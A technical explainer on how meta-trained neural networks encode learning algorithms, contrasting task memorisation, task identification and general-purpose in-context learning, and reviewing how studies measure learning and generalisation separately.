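# Learning and generalisation as separate axes for the algorithms that neural networks encode

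## What does it mean for a neural network to encode a learning algorithm?

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. To train it, a program feeds it inputs with known correct outputs, computes a number (the loss) that measures how wrong the network's outputs are, and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. This procedure, gradient descent, is a learning algorithm designed by people. Most networks learn only this way. Their weights stop changing when training ends, so a digit classifier that then processes a million more digits doesn't get any better at recognising them.

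Some trained networks can also keep improving without any change to their weights. When the input includes a few solved examples of a problem, the network predicts the next case better than it would without them, and more examples improve the prediction further. For example, a large language model can usually guess the category of a customer message better if its input includes twenty other messages with their categories. This is called in-context learning, a name that *Nested Learning* (2025) traces to a 2020 paper on language models by Brown and colleagues. The phenomenon is older than the name, and Irie and Gershman (2025), in *Fast weight programming and linear transformers*, stress that suitable training can produce it in any general-purpose network that processes sequences.

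A network of this kind carries out a learning procedure that nobody wrote down. *General-Purpose In-Context Learning by Meta-Learning Transformers* (Kirsch, Harrison and colleagues, 2022) proposed rating such procedures separately on how much they learn from their examples and how wide a range of problems they work on, because a network can do well on one and badly on the other.

### Slow weights and fast state

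A task is one problem with its own rule linking inputs to outputs, such as one regression line, one labelling of a set of images, or one maze. The context is the examples or observations of the current task that the network receives before it has to predict.

The network then learns at two speeds. During training, its weights change slowly, over thousands or millions of tasks. Within a single task, only its state changes, which is the memory that carries information from earlier inputs to the next prediction. In a recurrent network, which processes a sequence one item at a time, the state is a list of activations passed from step to step. In a transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, it is a store of vectors that grows with every item. Kirsch (2025), in *Automating AI Research*, describes this as an outer loop that adjusts the weights and an inner loop that updates the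 state. Erasing the state removes everything the network has learned about the current task but not its ability to learn it again, which is stored in the weights.

It may seem odd that fixed weights could contain a learning procedure. A construction by von Oswald and colleagues, which Irie and Gershman set out in detail, shows that they can. Take linear regression: inputs $z_t$, targets $y_t$, and a linear model whose weight matrix starts at zero. One step of gradient descent on the squared error (with a step size of 1) changes the matrix to $\sum_t y_t z_t^\top$, so for a new input $z^*$ the updated model predicts

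$$\sum_t y_t \,(z_t \cdot z^*).$$

That is a sum of the old targets, each weighted by how well its input lines up with the new one. A simplified attention layer, the component through which a transformer consults earlier items, computes sums of exactly this form: it compares a "query" vector from the current item with a "key" vector from each earlier item and adds up the corresponding "value" vectors in proportion. Fix the layer's weights so that the keys are the old inputs, the values are the old targets and the query is the new input, and the layer outputs what the linear model would have predicted after its training step. The layer computes no gradient, and none of its weights change. (This is an existence proof. It doesn't follow that networks trained in the usual way arrive at the same solution.)

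### The definition

Kirsch and colleagues define a learning algorithm by what it does. Consider any function of the form

$$\big(\{(x_i, y_i)\}_{i=1}^{N_D},\; x'\big) \mapsto y'$$

which takes a set $D$ of $N_D$ solved examples and a query $x'$, and returns a prediction $y'$. Such a function counts as a learning algorithm if its predictions improve as $D$ grows.

To meet the condition, a network must become more accurate when given more examples. A network that goes from 10% of queries right with no examples to 40% with a hundred has learned in this sense, while one that gets 95% right in both cases has not. Any mechanism that produces the improvement is acceptable. Gradient descent would qualify, and so would a program that stores the examples and copies the label of the one most similar to the query.

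The definition also doesn't specify which tasks the improvement has to appear on, and this matters. Younger, Hochreiter and Conwell (2001), in *Meta-Learning with Backpropagation*, trained a recurrent network on the sixteen possible Boolean functions of two arguments (AND, OR, XOR and so on). With its weights frozen, the network needed about ten examples to learn each function it was given, so it met the condition. But when they examined its memory cells, they found that the network had assigned the sixteen functions a binary code across four neurons. It was probably using the examples to look up which of sixteen familiar functions it was facing. They note that such enumeration could only work for small sets.

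Kirsch and colleagues therefore call a learning algorithm general-purpose only if it learns on a wide range of tasks. Algorithms can be general-purpose to different degrees, but none can learn on every possible task. *Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning* (2025) gives the standard "no free lunch" reason: a procedure that works because its tasks share some regularity cannot be expected to work on tasks wholly unrelated to them.

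The ambition to have machines discover their own learning algorithms goes back at least to Schmidhuber (1987), who argued in his thesis, *Evolutionary principles in self-referential learning*, that no small set of algorithms captures learning and that a system should therefore learn how to learn. Early attempts with neural networks mostly used evolutionary search, which becomes unworkable when there are many weights. In *Learning To Learn Using Gradient Descent*, Hochreiter, Younger and Conwell (2001) instead used gradient descent to train a recurrent network with 5,373 weights. After training on 128 quadratic functions of two variables, the network could approximate a new one from about 35 examples.

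*RL²* (Duan, Schulman and colleagues, 2016) applied the idea to reinforcement learning, where an agent acts and receives rewards instead of correct answers. The recurrent network kept its state between attempts at the same maze, so information from the first attempt could guide the second. Its state was reset only when the maze changed. On slot-machine problems with unknown payout rates, the trained agent did nearly as well as algorithms that people had designed for these problems, though with 50 machines and 500 pulls it collected a total reward of 439, compared with 464 for the best of them.

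### Meta-training

Meta-training is the process that produces such a network. What sets it apart from ordinary training, as Younger and colleagues observed, is the data. Ordinary training uses many examples of one mapping from inputs to outputs; meta-training uses many examples from each of many mappings. In the version of Kirsch and colleagues, one round goes like this:

1. Draw a task at random from the collection of training tasks, and draw a sequence of $N_D$ examples from it.
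2. Give the network the first input, with no examples before it, and score its prediction.
3. Reveal the correct answer along with the second input, score the prediction for that one, and carry on to the end of the sequence.
4. Add up the losses and adjust the weights by gradient descent to make the sum smaller. (In practice each adjustment averages over a batch of tasks.)

In symbols, with $\theta$ for the weights and $f_\theta$ for the network, meta-training minimises

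$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{D \sim p(D)} \left[ \sum_{j=1}^{N_D} \ell\big(f_\theta(D_{1:j-1},\, x_j),\; y_j\big) \right].$$

Here $p(D)$ is the distribution of training tasks, $D_{1:j-1}$ is the context, a prefix of the whole sequence, and $\ell$ is the loss on a single prediction. The first term scores a prediction made from an empty context, and the last scores one made from $N_D - 1$ examples.

Summing the loss over every prefix favours networks that learn quickly, because a network that needs fifty examples to work out the task adds fifty bad predictions to the sum, while one that needs five adds only five. Hochreiter and colleagues used the same kind of sum and noticed that sequence length affects which algorithm the network learns. On one family of functions, sequences of 64 examples produced an algorithm that settled in about 10 steps. Sequences of 1,000 produced one that took about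 50 steps but ended up more exact, presumably because a few early mistakes make up little of such a long sum.

The answers have to arrive one step late, because if the network received $y_j$ together with $x_j$, it could copy the answer to its output and learn nothing. Irie and Gershman describe an alternative in which the network receives complete question-and-answer examples, then a query with the answer left blank. *Universal Algorithm-Implicit Learning* (2026) uses this format. Irie and Gershman also point out that language models are already trained in the delayed form, since each next word in a text is the correct answer to the prediction just made. They therefore find it not very surprising that language models learn in context.

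The objective rewards low loss and contains no term for learning. If the training tasks are few enough, a network could in principle achieve low loss by recognising each task and recalling its answers.

### Scrambled digits

Kirsch and colleagues needed far more tasks for their main experiments than any existing collection offers, so they made their own from MNIST, a standard set of small images of the handwritten digits 0 to 9.

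An image is a list of $N_x$ pixel values. A random matrix $A$ and a random permutation $\rho$ of the ten labels define each task. The matrix has $N_x$ rows and columns, with each entry drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance $1/N_x$. Multiplying every image by $A$ makes each new pixel a random mixture of all the old ones, so the result looks like static to a person. The permutation changes the labels consistently, so every 3 might be labelled 7 and every 7 labelled 0.

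A learner can still group the scrambled images, because all the images in a task go through the same matrix and two that were similar before tend to stay similar. The spatial layout is lost, but Kirsch and colleagues argue that the problem doesn't depend on it, since a plain fully connected network trained by gradient descent does equally well when a random rotation mixes up its inputs.

The network is a small transformer, with four layers by default. At each step it receives a scrambled image and the label of the previous image (zeros at the first step), and it outputs a probability for each of the ten labels. A sequence has 100 images, so the last prediction can use 99 labelled examples. Nothing in the input identifies the matrix or the permutation. If the task is new and all labellings are equally likely, the network can do no better than 10% accuracy on the first image, and any later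 improvement has to come from the context.

Before meta-training begins, Kirsch and colleagues fix a list of matrix-and-permutation pairs, each defining a task. The list can be short or as long as $2^{25}$, about 34 million. Because they can change its length while keeping everything else the same, they can see how the number of tasks affects the algorithm the network ends up with.

### What counts as new

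At test time, the weights are frozen and all images come from the part of the dataset held out from meta-training. Beyond that, the tests have three degrees of novelty.

The easiest test takes a pair $(A, \rho)$ from the training list and changes only the images. This tests generalisation in the usual sense, but the task appeared in training, so a network could pass by storing something about that particular matrix.

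A new matrix and permutation create a task the network has not seen, so any such stored knowledge is useless. Knowledge about digits may still help, because every MNIST task scrambles the same ten shapes. How the images cluster, or how much they vary within a class, partly carries over between tasks.

The most demanding test changes the dataset as well. After meta-training on digits, Kirsch and colleagues tried their network on Fashion-MNIST (items of clothing), KMNIST (Japanese characters), CIFAR10 (colour photographs of animals and vehicles) and SVHN (house numbers in street photographs). They also tried it on a dataset of ten images of pure noise with random labels, where the only thing to learn is which label goes with each image.

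Even this last kind of novelty is limited, because every task has the same format, with ten classes, inputs of a fixed size, and labels that arrive one step late. Kirsch and colleagues acknowledge that their networks can take inputs and outputs of other sizes only through random projections. Success on clothing after training on digits is good evidence of breadth, but only within that format.

### The contrast with MAML

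Meta-training need not leave the whole learning procedure to the network. The best-known alternative is MAML, from Finn, Abbeel and Levine (2017), in *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks*. MAML meets a new task by changing the weights, with ordinary gradient descent:

$$\theta' = \theta - \alpha \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}(f_\theta)$$

where $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss on the few examples available and $\alpha$ the step size. Meta-training only chooses the starting point $\theta$, so that one or a few such steps leave the loss on further data from the same task as low as possible.

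Where the update rule comes from matters more here than whether learning changes weights or state. The line between changing weights and changing state is arguably thin, since *Learning without training* (Dherin, Munn and colleagues, 2025) proves that running a transformer block with a context is mathematically equivalent to running it without the context after a small change to some of its weights. In MAML, people supplied the update rule, and it works on almost any task. Even on a task unlike all its training tasks, MAML can still follow the gradient downhill, if perhaps slowly and from a poor start. Kirsch and colleagues therefore say that MAML inherits the generality of gradient descent. *A Survey of Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Beck, Vuorio and colleagues, 2023) draws the same contrast for agents. It reports that RL² has a hard time generalising to tasks from outside the training distribution,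 while MAML can learn such tasks, though only under specific conditions.

This kind of generality slows learning, at least on some problems. Finn and colleagues found that MAML beat recurrent learners at classifying images from a few examples. Kirsch and colleagues found it slower than their transformer on the much more varied scrambled tasks, and suggest that MAML depends largely on reusing features, which helps less when the tasks have little in common. Unlike MAML, the transformer has no hand-written learning rule, so its response to an unfamiliar task comes from the procedure that meta-training put into its weights.

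## What do the two axes say, and which kinds of algorithm do they tell apart?

Meta-training can encode very different algorithms in a network's weights. Kirsch and colleagues classify them along two axes. The learning axis measures how much predictions improve as the context grows. The generalisation axis measures how well the network performs on data points, tasks or datasets it didn't see in meta-training. The test images are always new, so in practice performance on new tasks and datasets distinguishes the networks.

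If each axis gets a plain yes or no, there are four kinds of algorithm:

| | Does not generalise | Generalises |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Does not learn | **Task memorisation:** good at once on seen tasks, poor on unseen ones | **Zero-shot generalisation:** good at once on seen and unseen tasks |
| Learns | **Task identification:** improves with examples, but only on seen tasks or very similar ones | **General-purpose learning algorithm:** improves with examples on seen tasks and on markedly different unseen ones |

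"At once" means with an empty context.

### A network of each kind

The simplest memoriser in the paper is an ordinary classifier with two hidden layers. It receives a single scrambled digit, with no context to learn from, and outputs a label, using the same weights for every task. The number of tasks it could handle grew in proportion to its size, but it failed on any new scrambling. A transformer that receives a context can behave the same way. After meta-training on few enough tasks, its accuracy doesn't rise between the first image and the last.

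Kirsch describes a memoriser, a recurrent network that controls an agent in a small grid. The grid holds a heart worth one point and a trap worth minus one, both placed at random. After meta-training in this grid, the network went straight for the heart from its first episode. When Kirsch swapped the two rewards, the network kept collecting hearts and lost points, even though its input included the reward after every move.

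Task identification appears when Kirsch and colleagues train their transformer on more tasks. The transformer then improves over the course of a sequence, but only on tasks it was trained on. The Boolean-function network of Younger and colleagues is probably another example of task identification.

With enough tasks, the transformer becomes a general-purpose learner, at least by the experiment's standards. Its performance improves on new scramblings of digits and on scrambled pictures of clothing. In the grid, Kirsch tested a second network, whose architecture gives no input or output a fixed role. It got almost no reward at first, then found out by trial and error which object gave a reward, and could also do so after the swap.

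Kirsch and colleagues mention zero-shot generalisation only as something to rule out, and give no network as an example of it. A network that does well on new tasks might not be learning at all, so they checked that its accuracy rose with the number of examples. Suppose each task rotates all the digits by one fixed angle and leaves the labels unchanged. A network meta-trained on a few hundred angles would probably recognise a 3 at an angle not used in training, even on the first image. It would generalise to the new task in the same way that any good classifier generalises to a new picture.

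### When a network can do without the context

With an empty context, a memoriser can identify the current task only from the query. Pure memorisation therefore works only if the query is enough to identify the task, or if the tasks all have the same answer to that query.

Yin, Tucker and colleagues (2019), in *Meta-Learning without Memorization*, illustrate this with a problem about objects. Each task concerns one object. The input is a picture of it, and the output is how far it has turned from its own standard position. If there are few training objects, a network can recognise the object, recall its standard position and ignore the examples. This fails on a new object, because only the examples reveal what its standard position is. Yin and colleagues call memorisation complete when

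$$I(\hat{y}^*;\, \mathcal{D} \mid x^*, \theta) = 0,$$

that is, when the prediction $\hat{y}^*$ shares no information with the context $\mathcal{D}$ once the query $x^*$ and the weights $\theta$ are fixed. Put plainly, changing the examples never changes the prediction.

The other illustration is a system that suggests prescriptions. Each patient is a task, the medical history is the context, and the current symptoms are the query. A system that had memorised its training patients would ignore the history. It would still do passably on new patients, because symptoms are a fairly good guide to the right drug for anyone. So the same network would be a memoriser on some measures and a weak zero-shot generaliser on others.

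The usual way to prevent memorisation is to shuffle the labels between tasks. If cats are class 1 in one task and class 2 in another, no function of the picture alone can get both right. *Meta-Learning Requires Meta-Augmentation* (Rajendran, Irpan and Jang, 2020) measured the effect of shuffling on Mini-ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 100 classes. Each task had five classes with one example of each. Accuracy was 30% when the training tasks were fixed groups of classes with fixed labels. Shuffling the labels within the same groups raised it to 43%, and drawing fresh groups as well raised it only to 46%.

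The learner in that experiment was MAML, so a hand-written update rule doesn't prevent memorisation. MAML can learn starting weights that already solve all the training tasks, which leaves the gradient steps almost nothing to correct. But the opportunity to memorise doesn't always hurt performance. On Omniglot, a set of 1,623 handwritten characters, Rajendran and colleagues got 98% accuracy with or without shuffling, provided they stopped training early.

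A network can memorise the scrambled digits even though their labels are also shuffled, presumably because each permutation on the fixed list comes with its own matrix, which leaves a recognisable pattern in the image. The network can thus identify the matrix from a single scrambled image, and so infer the labelling. Otherwise, the classifier with no context could hardly have handled many tasks.

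By contrast, *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (Raventós, Paul and colleagues, 2023) uses linear regression, where a task is a hidden vector $\mathbf{w}$ and each target is $y = \mathbf{w}^\top\mathbf{x}$ plus noise with variance $\sigma^2$. The inputs $\mathbf{x}$ come from the same normal distribution in every task, so the query contains no information about $\mathbf{w}$.

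Now take a network that has stored its $M$ training vectors perfectly and can do nothing else. With an empty context, the best it can do is predict with their average. For the $k$-th prediction, after $k-1$ examples, the best estimate is

$$\hat{\mathbf{w}}_k = \sum_{i=1}^{M} p_i\, \mathbf{w}^{(i)}, \qquad p_i \propto \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_{j=1}^{k-1} \big(y_j - \mathbf{w}^{(i)\top}\mathbf{x}_j\big)^2\Big).$$

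Each stored vector gets a weight that shrinks exponentially with its squared error on the examples so far, so one vector usually soon has nearly all the weight. The network improves with context, but it can only predict with a blend of the vectors it has stored. Raventós and colleagues found that transformers meta-trained on up to about 64 tasks performed like this formula on seen tasks and poorly on new ones. So in this setting, unless there is only one training task, even a network that stores only its training tasks has to use the context as well as its memory to do well.

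Other cases fall in between. *On the Importance of Gating* (2026) uses a fixed set of points, each with a usual label of +1 or −1. The context contains the points with their labels, but each label is flipped with probability $\epsilon$, and the correct answer is the label shown. A network that ignores the context and recalls the usual label is right with probability $1-\epsilon$, which is 99% when $\epsilon = 0.01$ and 50% when $\epsilon = 0.5$.

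### One word, several meanings

Papers written since 2022 often say "memorisation" where Kirsch and colleagues would say task identification. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) compares transformers with two formulas, a memorising predictor and a generalising predictor. In one experiment, the network receives the colours of balls drawn from an urn and predicts the next colour. The memorising predictor averages the contents of all the urns from meta-training, giving more weight to those that better fit the draws. The generalising predictor counts the colours drawn so far and adds a small constant to each count. Both use the context and improve as it grows.

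If $s$ is the sequence so far and $f_{\mathbf{w}}$ is the prediction that would be right if $\mathbf{w}$ were the task, both predictors average $f_{\mathbf{w}}$ over tasks, weighted by the probability $p(\mathbf{w} \mid s)$. The memorising predictor starts with probability only on the seen tasks, while the generalising predictor starts with probability on every task in the distribution from which the seen ones came. Park, Lubana and colleagues (2024) make the same distinction in *Competition Dynamics Shape Algorithmic Phases of In-Context Learning*, under the names retrieval and inference. Their data are Markov chains, random sequences in which the probability of the next item depends only on the current one.

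Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, also use Markov chains but return to calling the two strategies memorisation and generalisation. They point out that identifying a known chain takes a shorter context than estimating a new one. With ten possible items, a new chain has a hundred transition probabilities to estimate, while identification only requires telling the stored chains apart, but the network must keep every chain in its weights. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Context and Diversity Matter*, use the term environment recognition for world models, which are networks that predict what an agent will observe next. Environment recognition has the same structure, with one stored model per training environment, weighted by that environment's probability given the context.

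Some older terms match the two-axis scheme better. Rajendran and colleagues distinguish memorisation overfitting, where the examples don't affect the prediction, from learner overfitting, where the network uses the examples successfully but only on training tasks. These are very nearly task memorisation and task identification. By contrast, *In-context Learning of Single-index Targets* (2026) uses memorisation to mean accuracy on the training tasks, however the network achieves it, rather than a kind of algorithm. Kirsch and colleagues also use the term loosely in their appendix, where they put memorisers and identifiers in one "memorization" cluster.

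*What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context* (Pan, Gao and colleagues, 2023) defines "task recognition" in language models as using the inputs and labels in the context, but not how they are paired. For example, film reviews and the words "positive" and "negative" are enough to suggest sentiment classification, even if the labels are wrong. The regression formula above, however, weights each stored vector by its errors on the actual pairs, so shuffling the targets would usually make it give the most weight to the wrong vector.

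Pan and colleagues contrast task recognition with task learning, in which the model learns a new mapping from the pairs. They concede that a model might do this by matching the pairs to concepts from its training, which would be "an advanced form of 'task recognition'". In the terms used here, that would be task identification.

| Term in the paper | Where | Nearest equivalent in the two-axis scheme |
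| --- | --- | --- |
| complete memorization | Yin and colleagues | task memorisation |
| memorization overfitting | Rajendran and colleagues | task memorisation |
| memorization | *On the Importance of Gating* | task memorisation |
| learner overfitting | Rajendran and colleagues | task identification |
| memorizing predictor | Wurgaft and colleagues | task identification, mostly |
| memorization | Gibson and colleagues | task identification |
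| retrieval | Park and colleagues | task identification |
| environment recognition | Wang and colleagues | task identification |
| task recognition | Pan and colleagues | overlaps with task identification, but ignores the pairing |
| memorization | *In-context Learning of Single-index Targets* | none (a score on seen tasks) |

The "mostly" is needed because Wurgaft and colleagues also count "in-weights learning" in classification as a case of their memorising predictor. In-weights learning usually means recalling an item's label from the weights. This needs no context, so it is closer to task memorisation.

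### Few-shot learners and general-purpose learners

In his thesis, Kirsch draws a broader contrast between two aims of meta-learning. He writes that most of the field has worked on few-shot learners, which adapt very quickly to new tasks from one family. Handling a different family requires another round of meta-training, which produces another algorithm. A general-purpose meta-learner would produce one algorithm that people could reuse almost anywhere, as they reuse gradient descent. Kirsch argues that until meta-learned algorithms generalise this way, they can't fully replace human-designed ones.

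A few-shot learner learns quickly, so it scores high on the learning axis. Its place on the generalisation axis is less clear, because it can handle unseen tasks if they are similar enough to the seen ones.

A network meta-trained on a narrower range of tasks can perform better on those tasks. Kirsch meta-trained networks on slot machines with different numbers of arms, using an architecture that allows arms to be added later. He measured regret, the reward a learner misses by not always pulling the best arm. On two-arm machines, over 100 pulls, the network meta-trained on two arms had a regret of 4.2, compared with 12 for one meta-trained on eight. On machines with eight or more arms, the two-arm network did far worse than the others. Kirsch's explanation is that two arms permit a more specialised solution.

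A system can, however, combine specialised knowledge with a general learning procedure. Kirsch and colleagues passed images through a network already trained on ordinary photographs and gave its outputs, randomly mixed as before, to their transformer. After about 100 examples of CIFAR10's colour photographs, accuracy was around 45%, compared with 19% from raw pixels, and the transformer still learned on other datasets. The specialised knowledge was in the image network, and the general learning procedure was in the transformer.

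### Does the scheme hold up?

One objection to the four boxes is that they turn matters of degree into yes or no. Kirsch and colleagues define both axes by extent, and some results suggest that the boundaries between the boxes are not sharp. Park and colleagues could reproduce a transformer's predictions almost exactly as a weighted mixture of retrieval and inference algorithms, so one network can be partly an identifier and partly something more general. In *In-context Learning of Single-index Targets*, the gap between seen and unseen tasks narrowed as the number of training tasks rose from 24 to 192. As it narrowed, one type of learner became less accurate on seen tasks, while the other mainly improved on unseen ones.

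Turnbull and Simon (2026), in *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning*, studied the regression problem of Raventós and colleagues with kernel machines, which predict from a fixed measure of similarity between inputs. As the data increased, these machines learned the memorising solution in parts, starting with those that depend on the simplest statistics of the training tasks. These simple parts alone come close to the generalising solution. On this account, a network that generalises has merely underfitted the memorising solution, and will learn the rest of it with more training.

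But the categories do have some experimental support. Gibson and colleagues found distinct internal circuits for the strategies they compared. Kirsch and colleagues varied the number of tasks around the point where general learning appears, and repeated meta-training on images of digits 32 times for each number. Almost all the runs fell into two separate groups, one that generalised and one that didn't. The change looked much smoother on images of clothing, so how well the categories fit seems to depend on the data.

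A more serious problem is that a network's place on the generalisation axis depends on which datasets are used to test it. After 99 examples, the transformer of Kirsch and colleagues got 74% on newly scrambled digits, 62% on clothing, 53% on Japanese characters, 19% on colour photographs and 15% on house numbers, where guessing gives 10%. Someone who tested it only on clothing would call it general-purpose, but might say it had barely learned if they had tested it only on house numbers instead. The low score on house numbers is partly because they are hard to learn from 99 examples by any method. A classifier trained on them by gradient descent got 10%. A low score on a new dataset can therefore reflect difficult data as well as a narrow learner, so it needs to be compared with the scores of other methods.

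The word "generalising" has the same problem in the regression and Markov-chain papers, where the unseen tasks come from the same distribution as the seen ones. A transformer that solves every new linear problem of this kind has gone beyond identification, but that is no evidence that it could learn a curve. A "generalising predictor" is therefore not necessarily a "general-purpose learning algorithm", which has to improve on markedly different tasks.

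Finally, "generalises" can mean two things. Kirsch and colleagues define the generalisation axis by whether a network *performs well* on unseen tasks, but they define the general-purpose learner by whether it *improves* on them. A zero-shot generaliser generalises only in the first sense, because it performs well on unseen tasks without improving. A network that reaches 90% on seen tasks but climbs only from 10% to 30% on an unseen one has carried over some of its ability to improve but not much of its performance.

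One remedy is to plot accuracy against the number of examples, once for seen tasks and once for unseen ones, as small sketches in the original table do. The two curves contain everything the labels are meant to summarise, and they also cover cases that fit none of the four boxes. For example, a network might recall its training tasks immediately but learn new ones from examples, so its accuracy would improve greatly on unseen tasks and not at all on seen ones.

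## How is each axis measured without the other distorting it?

Kirsch and colleagues measure learning as a network's accuracy on the last image of a sequence, after 99 labelled examples, minus its accuracy on the first image, before it has seen any. They measure this on a task from the training list, a new scrambling of the same dataset, and a new scrambling of a different dataset. A gain on only the training task suggests task identification, while gains on all three suggest a general-purpose learner.

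The subtraction removes whatever the network could already do without examples, as a measure of learning should, but it makes a gain of zero ambiguous. A memoriser that gets 95% on both the first and the last image has a gain of zero, even though it is useless on new tasks. A zero-shot generaliser that gets 80% both times on tasks it has never seen also has a gain of zero.

### Four numbers

We need four numbers to tell these networks apart: the initial and final accuracy on both seen and unseen tasks. The figures in this table are invented for illustration and assume ten equally likely classes, so guessing gives 10% accuracy. The last column is the final accuracy on seen tasks minus the final accuracy on unseen tasks.

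| Network | Seen tasks, first to last | Unseen tasks, first to last | Gain on seen | Gain on unseen | Final gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Memoriser | 95 to 95 | 10 to 10 | 0 | 0 | 85 |
| Identifier | 10 to 95 | 10 to 12 | 85 | 2 | 83 |
| Zero-shot generaliser | 80 to 80 | 80 to 80 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| General learner | 10 to 75 | 10 to 74 | 65 | 64 | 1 |

The gains don't separate the memoriser from the zero-shot generaliser. The gap does, but it hardly separates the memoriser from the identifier, or the zero-shot generaliser from the general learner. Gains and gap together distinguish all four, but they don't measure how well the network performs. A network that only guesses has zero gains and zero gap, just like the zero-shot generaliser.

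The first accuracy on unseen tasks is 10% in three of the four rows, but it is needed to distinguish a network that improves from 10% to 80% on new tasks from one that gets 80% on them from the start. A test on familiar tasks alone is a poor guide, because it would rank the identifier as the best learner of the four, with a larger gain and a higher final score than the general learner.

Each set of four numbers should also come from a single network, because repeated training runs can split into two groups, as they did for Kirsch and colleagues. If half the runs produced the identifier above and half produced the general learner, their average on unseen tasks would rise from 10% to 43%, which would not match the result for any of the networks.

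Wang and colleagues report all four numbers for networks that predict the next camera image as an agent moves through a maze. They score each prediction in decibels by how closely it matches the real image (higher is better), after 1 step in the maze and after up to 10,000. Three of their networks show quite different patterns:

| Network | Training mazes | Seen mazes, 1 to 10,000 steps | Unseen mazes, 1 to 10,000 steps |
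| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| L2World | 32,000 | 16.80 to 25.05 | 16.37 to 24.65 |
| Dreamer | 128 | 17.13 to 22.43 | 14.26 to 13.50 |
| Navigation World Model | 32,000 | 20.84 to 21.06 | 16.20 to 17.85 |

L2World, which Wang and colleagues designed for long contexts, improves by about 8 decibels in both familiar and new mazes. Dreamer improves by 5 decibels in familiar mazes and gets slightly worse in new ones. The Navigation World Model uses only the last four images, so it can't accumulate much information about a maze. It barely improves in familiar mazes, but it starts 4.6 decibels higher there than in new ones, presumably because of its weights.

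### The gap between new and familiar tasks

Lu, Letey and colleagues (2025), in *Asymptotic theory of in-context learning by linear attention*, use the gap as their main measure of generalisation. Their tasks are linear regressions, so they work with errors instead of accuracies:

$$g_{\text{task}} = e_{\text{new}} - e_{\text{seen}}.$$

Both errors are measured on fresh data. The tests differ only in whether the hidden vector that defines the task is new or comes from the training set. Noise, dimension and context length are the same in both, so their effects largely cancel.

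Lu and colleagues justify the measure with two known formulas. Ridge regression, a standard method that fits a line using only the examples in the context, has exactly the same error on both kinds of task, so its gap is zero. The formula from the previous section that blends stored training vectors has a large gap unless the number of training tasks is enormous, and they use it as the benchmark for a "pure memorizer".

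A small gap between the errors on new and familiar tasks is good only if both errors are small. A predictor that always answers zero has about the same error on both, so it would count as an excellent generaliser by this measure alone.

### Comparing predictions with known formulas

Two networks can have the same error and still make different predictions. Where the optimal predictors are known, it is possible to check which of them a network resembles. Raventós and colleagues give a transformer and a formula the same contexts and average the squared difference between their predictions:

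$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{KD}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big(f_\theta(S_k) - \hat{y}_k\big)^2\right].$$

Here $S_k$ is the context and query for the $k$-th prediction, $f_\theta(S_k)$ is the network's answer, $\hat{y}_k$ is the formula's answer, $K$ is the number of predictions in a sequence and $D$ is the dimension of the problem. The comparison uses the same two formulas as Lu and colleagues, and is made separately for seen and new tasks.

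Measuring the distance between the network and the formula removes much of the effect of difficulty. If the data are very noisy, both will have large errors, but the distance between them can still be zero.

Wurgaft and colleagues combine the two distances into one score. With $h$ for the network, $M$ for the memorising predictor, $G$ for the generalising one and $d$ for the distance between two sets of predictions, the score is

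$$d_{\text{rel}} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{d(h,G) - d(h,M)}{d(G,M)} + 1\right).$$

A network that predicts exactly like $G$ scores 0, and one that predicts exactly like $M$ scores 1. This makes results comparable across different problems, and Wurgaft and colleagues use this score for urns, regression and classification. But a score of 0.5 could mean that the network is halfway between the two predictors or equally far from both, as an untrained network might be, so they also report the network's distance from each predictor.

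The comparison also works only where the two formulas disagree. After many examples of a familiar task, both are close to the right answer, so a network close to one will be close to the other. New tasks are more informative, because the memorising predictor keeps making errors on them that the generalising one doesn't. And the method needs such formulas, which exist for regression and urns but not for photographs or ordinary language.

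### Corrupting the context

Another way to test whether a network uses its examples is to damage them and see whether its predictions get worse. A complete memoriser, as Yin and colleagues define it, would make the same predictions anyway.

Different ways of corrupting the data test for different things. Park and colleagues shuffle all the items in their Markov-chain sequences, which preserves the frequency of each item but destroys the information about which item tends to follow which. If the predictions change a lot, the network was using the order. If they hardly change, it was probably using only the frequencies. The same shuffle would not be useful in linear regression, because the order of the examples doesn't affect the best prediction. A useful test there is to keep the inputs in place and swap their targets, which destroys only the rule relating them. Wrong labels have the same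 effect in classification.

These tests show that a network depends on its context, but so does an identifier. Wang and colleagues tried to distinguish identifiers from learners by how much performance drops when the context is damaged. They shuffled 20% or 50% of the observations in a maze sequence and left the actions unchanged. Performance dropped more for the network meta-trained on 32,000 mazes than for the one meta-trained on 128. They argue that a network that recognises a familiar maze takes most of its information from its weights, while one that learns the maze has to get it from the context. That seems plausible, but a network that gains more from its context also has more to lose when the context is damaged, so the size of the drop is weak evidence about the kind of algorithm.

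### Improvement that comes from the nearest familiar task

A network can improve on an unseen task without learning it. Suppose (the numbers are again invented) that each task is a line $y = wx$, that the inputs have mean 0 and variance 1, and that the training slopes are −3, 0 and 3. An identifier receives examples from a line with slope 2.5. Before it sees any, it predicts with the average training slope, 0, so its mean squared error is $2.5^2 = 6.25$. After enough examples it settles on slope 3, and the error falls to $0.5^2 = 0.25$. This is a 96% reduction, but the identifier would never reach a slope of 2.5, however many examples it received.

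The remaining 0.25 is the best-matching error, which Wang and colleagues define as the error left when the closest seen task stands in for the new one. In their notation it is

$$\min_{e \in \mathcal{E}} \mathrm{TV}(\hat{p}_{\theta,e},\, p_{e_0}),$$

where $\mathcal{E}$ is the set of training environments, $\hat{p}_{\theta,e}$ is the network's stored model of environment $e$, $p_{e_0}$ is the true behaviour of the new environment, and TV (total variation) is a distance between probability distributions. They prove upper bounds on the error in a new environment. For an identifier, the bound is the sum of a recognition error, which shrinks as the context grows, and the best-matching error, which doesn't. The bound for a network that learns the environment from its context has no such permanent part.

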